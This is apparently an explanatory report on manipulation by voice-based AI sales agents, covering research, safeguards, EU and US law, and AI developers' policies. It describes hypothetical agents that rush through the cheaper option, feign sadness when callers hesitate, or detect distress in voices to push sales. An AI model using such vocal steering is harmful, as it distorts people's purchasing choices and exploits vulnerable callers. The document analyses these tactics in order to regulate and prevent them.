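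The evidence on older people is mostly about which style of assistant they prefer. Zhang and colleagues cite research suggesting that older adults may prefer an informal assistant, while middle-aged adults accept formal and informal ones about equally. This doesn't show that older people are easier to persuade. Zhang and colleagues found that demographic differences mattered little, but their sample was too small and too young to show much about old age. El-Sayed and colleagues do list age among the factors that affect how easily people are persuaded in general.

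Genç and colleagues cite a study in which 72% of teenagers used an AI companion, so a persuasive agent could reach many of them. But this figure doesn't establish whether an agent's voice would sway teenagers more than it would sway adults. Zhang and colleagues mention research in which personalisation, such as using a child's name, had no significant effect on children, but this finding is too narrow to be reassuring.

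A person's state at the time may matter more than their age. Susser and colleagues describe a leaked Facebook document from 2017. According to an Australian newspaper, it explained how the company could tell when users as young as 14 felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook denied that it offered advertisers a way to target people by emotional state. A voice agent could look for similar signs in how a caller speaks. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which adapting to people's feelings, partly by analysing the sound of their voices, made dialogues shorter and more persuasive. A rule against selling to callers who sound distressed would protect adults as well as teenagers. It would also avoid assuming that all older people are gullible, an assumption that could become an excuse for overriding their choices.

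### Safeguards

Developers could have the agent say every option in the same way. The experiment on permission requests came close to testing this, but produced only weak evidence that people accept less often when they hear both options at the same speed.

Equal treatment of the options is easiest with a chain of separate models, because a single speech model may stress one option without being told to. The rule should apply to the options and not to every word, so that the agent can still slow down for the price. The rule would not address the sad sales agent, whose tone affects the whole call.

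Letting users choose the voice makes the biggest difference for the health coach, but the company still decides which voices to offer and which one is the default. Someone who picks a warm voice for exercise may not want to hear sales offers in it. An agent could therefore switch to a plain voice whenever it asks for money or data, unless the user has chosen otherwise. None of the experiments described so far tested whether control over the voice protects people's choices.

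A written record would let callers reread the terms and compare plans. Researchers have tested text alongside speech mainly to see how people perceive an agent or its answers. Text on a screen may do little to weaken the effect of a voice, since participants in the study by Cohn and colleagues found spoken answers more credible even with the text in front of them. A record is most useful if it arrives before the caller pays and the company also keeps the audio, since the text won't show how the agent sounded.

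A pause before consent should help most against pressure that depends on the conversation, such as the sad agent's. A few seconds of silence on the phone might only add to the discomfort, so it would be better for the agent to send the offer in writing, end the call and let the caller accept the next day at the same price. This wouldn't undo ordinary persuasion, which can last much longer than a day. None of the experiments described so far tested such a pause on purchases or permissions. A company could test one by randomly assigning callers to a sad or a neutral voice, and to buying immediately or the next day. If the sad voice sold more only when callers had to decide on the phone, its advantage probably came from the pressure of the call rather than from anything they had learned about Pro.

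## What laws and developers' rules say

The EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation by AI, in speech or in text. The main US rule on AI voices governs whether a company may place a call, and hardly covers how the voice is used once someone answers. Neither limits pitch, pace or tone, so a regulator who objected to how an agent says "Pro" would have to rely on more general provisions.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

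Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour and the result causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The techniques must distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

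The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over the interpretation.

Suppose someone asks a home voice assistant to order batteries. It offers two packs of the same quality, reading out the €9 one quickly and the €12 one slowly. The company chose this delivery because it raised the share of people who took the €12 pack from 40% to 46% in its tests.

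The technique is the easiest element to establish. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include spoken messages too quiet to notice and misdirection, drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. Hurrying through the description of the cheaper pack looks like misdirection. It could also count as a purposefully manipulative technique, a category that covers designs that exploit mental shortcuts.

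Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban can apply even when people notice an attempt to influence them, because they may still be unable to resist it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The ban can also cover unintended manipulation, such as a sales trick that software discovers by itself. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions.

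Distortion is harder to show. A regulator only has to show that the technique is likely to change decisions, and doesn't have to find a customer who would otherwise have bought the €9 pack. But the Commission wants a substantial impact rather than a minor influence, and usually judges it by how an average member of the group would react. With six extra sales per 100 customers, at least 94 of the 100 could have bought the same pack anyway, so the company could argue that the average customer's choice didn't change.

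It could also deny that it impaired anyone's decision, since customers heard both prices. The Commission might answer that an informed decision includes understanding how the system may affect one's behaviour, and that these customers did not understand this. The Commission's argument would be stronger if the assistant had mumbled the lower price so that people missed it.

Significant harm is the hardest element to prove for a cheap purchase, and the case would almost certainly fail for lack of it. Over a million orders, the slow speech would sell 60,000 extra €12 packs and cost customers €180,000, but no one would lose more than €3 on an order. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but they also require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. Short-lived, reversible harm counts for less, and customers can usually return batteries.

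If the assistant sold loans instead, a customer could lose enough to meet the harm requirement. The dispute would then be about distortion. Published research would be of little use to the regulator, because changing the pace of one word had no clear effect on permission requests, so the best evidence would be the company's own tests.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Commission's examples include selling unnecessary insurance to older people with reduced cognitive abilities. Loneliness doesn't count as a social situation here, since anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

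### The duty to reveal an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design conversational agents so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. A smart speaker that someone bought and set up may not need this notice, but a phone agent that says "mhmm" probably does.

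The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* explains that the amendment moved most of the rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 but left Article 50 largely unchanged. The amendment also added bans to Article 5, unrelated to persuasion, on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. These bans apply from 2 December 2026.

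Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks in synthetic audio. Systems that were on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. The marks help software detect synthetic speech, but someone listening on the phone may not hear them.

The general notice covers only the agent's identity, one of the four things a caller may know about it. The agent need not reveal that it earns more from Pro or that it slows down when it says "Pro". Article 50 also requires a company to tell people if it uses a system to recognise emotions from their voices. This would apply to a sales agent that detects hesitation in a caller's voice and responds by sounding sad.

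Giving the notice doesn't excuse a company from other rules. The Commission says that disclosure reduces the risk of deception, but that a system may still break Article 5 if it distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm despite the notice.

### European consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits the battery order better. It covers anything a business does or leaves out in connection with a sale, so it applies to voice-only services as fully as to websites. A practice can be unfair without causing significant harm if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase. The directive also treats important information as missing if a business gives it unclearly or at the wrong time, which would cover a mumbled price. According to the guidelines on the AI Act, the Court of Justice has found that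 even accurate information can mislead through the way it is presented.

The regulator would still have to show that the delivery was likely to change the average consumer's decision, so this law might not cover a slight change of pace either. But the case would no longer fail because the consumer lost only €3.

The EU's best-known rule on deceptive patterns, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, would probably not apply to a software company's phone agent. It bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The definition of an interface covers any software, not just screens. But an online platform here means a service that stores its users' content and makes it public, such as a marketplace or social network, and the phone agent is not one. Article 25 also excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which removes most sales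 to consumers. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that deceptive patterns can also count as manipulative techniques under the AI Act, but only where significant harm is likely.

EU media law bans subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* points out. But the law's definition of such advertising requires images, so the ban doesn't cover a voice assistant that only talks.

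Rules on telephone selling are older and more concrete. A company that phones a consumer to sell something must state its identity and the commercial purpose of the call at the start. EU countries may also make the sale binding only once the customer has signed the offer or agreed in writing. This is close to the safeguard of a written offer and a pause, and it works whether the pressure came from a voice or an argument. Consumers can usually cancel a distance purchase within 14 days. EU privacy law requires prior consent for marketing calls made by machines without human intervention.

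### AI voices in US phone calls

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake Joe Biden voice urged them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The ruling only applies existing restrictions on artificial and recorded voices to AI, as JD Supra explains. The headline of the FCC's press release, "FCC makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal", therefore overstates it (FCC, 2024).

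Under the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), a company generally needs prior express consent before it calls a home or mobile phone with an artificial voice. For telemarketing, the consent must be in writing, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). A company can't avoid the rule by having a human operate the voice during the call.

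The rule is easy to enforce because nobody has to measure persuasion or harm. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. A campaign of 10,000 calls without consent could cost the caller at least $5 million.

Once someone has consented, the law doesn't control how warm, sad or insistent the agent sounds. It also restricts only calls that a company makes, so a person who phones a software company to ask about Basic and Pro gets no protection from it.

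In August 2024, the FCC proposed requiring companies to disclose their use of AI when they ask for consent and at the start of each call, but a proposal isn't binding. The FCC's ruling that AI voices are "artificial" has also been less secure since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal district courts don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of this law. A judge could now decide otherwise, although the ordinary meaning of "artificial" favours the FCC.

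### Federal consumer law and state rules on bots

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in any medium. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

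The FTC's longstanding policy is that a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. Sixty thousand losses of $3 could therefore count in the United States, though they probably wouldn't under the AI Act. The FTC would still have to show that customers who heard both prices could not have avoided the loss. It has used its general powers against deceptive patterns before. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel, but that case was mainly about on-screen design.

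Several states have passed laws on bots. They deal mostly with disclosure, and their definitions determine whether they reach a phone agent.

| State law | What it requires | Does it reach a sales agent on the phone? |
|---|---|---|
| California, bots (2019) | Bots may not hide what they are in order to deceive people into a purchase or a vote | Probably not, because it covers online communication |
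| Utah, generative AI (2024, amended 2025) | In consumer transactions, the business must reveal the AI if the consumer clearly asks | Yes |
| Maine, chatbots (2025) | Businesses must give clear notice if a reasonable consumer could mistake the AI for a human | Yes, because it covers spoken conversation |
| New York, AI companions (2025) | Notice at the start and every three hours in long conversations | No, unless the agent also acts as a companion |
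| California, companion chatbots (2026) | Notice if a reasonable person could think the chatbot is human, plus protections for minors and people at risk of suicide | No, it excludes customer-service bots |

California's law on companion chatbots also excludes a stand-alone smart speaker, as long as it doesn't sustain a relationship with the user or produce replies likely to provoke emotion. A speaker could lose this exemption because of a warm, expressive voice. The law would then impose disclosure and safety duties, but it wouldn't ban using that voice to sell.

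### OpenAI's change of approach

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for before releasing a model. The first version, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories, and OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice for persuasiveness while that version applied.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit, but did not say which criteria it failed. Measurability is an unlikely reason, because many experiments have measured persuasion by AI. Severity is more plausible, because OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If an agent's steering cost buyers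 $3 per battery order, it would take more than 30 billion orders to cause even $100 billion in losses.

OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the risks need solutions across society. That argument is reasonable for a propaganda campaign that uses several companies' models, but less so for a voice that OpenAI designs and can test before release. Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) objected to the removal, as did the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, which also rejected the broader policy of defending only against threats that the company can already describe in detail.

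A year later, OpenAI brought manipulation back in a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under a California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The manipulation entry gives influence operations and election interference as examples but doesn't mention voice. OpenAI sets risk levels for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor models after release instead of testing them beforehand.

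Monitoring could catch a network of accounts spreading propaganda. It is less suited to catching a phone agent that sounds sad when callers hesitate, because each call looks like ordinary customer service.

In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The reason was the Astra model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not its ability to persuade.

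### Rules for models and their users

In September 2025, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI by adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. It does not distinguish between speech and text, and an ordinary sales call would fall far below it.

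Developers' rules for how models should behave come closer to covering everyday persuasion. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from pursuing its own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis. Stressing the word "Pro" is selective emphasis, but when a software company tells the agent to sell Pro, the agenda is the company's. The Spec's guidance on spoken conversation covers matters such as accents, length and interruptions. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, fill part of the gap by forbidding customers from using its services to manipulate or deceive people.

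Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to influence people only by legitimate means. It allows appeals to emotion if they are accurate and relevant. By that standard, an agent could mention that losing a team's files would be upsetting, but could not pretend to be sad when a user declines an offer.

Such rules may not control how an agent sounds. In a chain of separate models, the LLM could follow every rule about honest wording while a developer sets the synthesiser to hurry through the word "Basic". A single speech model could apply the rules to its own tone, but only if its developer trains and tests it for that. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o's voice did not check whether the model would change its tone to steer someone towards a product.

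### Specific rules or general law

One argument for specific rules is that developers can't be sure how much emphasis is lawful. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, criticised the draft of Article 5 for using ambiguous terms and not naming the manipulation techniques that AI might use. The Commission's guidelines have since added examples, but none about the pace or tone of a sales pitch. Enforcement is also difficult when a regulator has to prove an effect on users' decisions and only the company has good data. A rule that an agent must deliver "Accept" and "Decline" in the same way would remove the need for that proof, much as the US consent rule removes the need to prove harm.

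The main argument for relying on general consumer law is that evidence for vocal persuasion is limited. Lawmakers would be regulating pace and pitch before anyone has shown that either can reliably change what people buy. A strict rule on voice could also stop an agent from slowing down when it states a price or speaks to someone who needs slower speech. Companies could comply with the rule and put the same pressure into the wording, where the evidence of influence is stronger, while consumer law already covers both voice and wording.

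This argument is convincing against detailed limits on how an agent may sound, but weaker against rules about records. Lawmakers could require companies to keep the audio of sales calls for a limited time, along with the results of any tests that compared sales across different voices, and to show both to regulators on request. A regulator could then find out whether a company had noticed that more callers chose Pro when the agent rushed through "Basic", and what the company did next. Recordings also create privacy risks, so access would have to be narrow.
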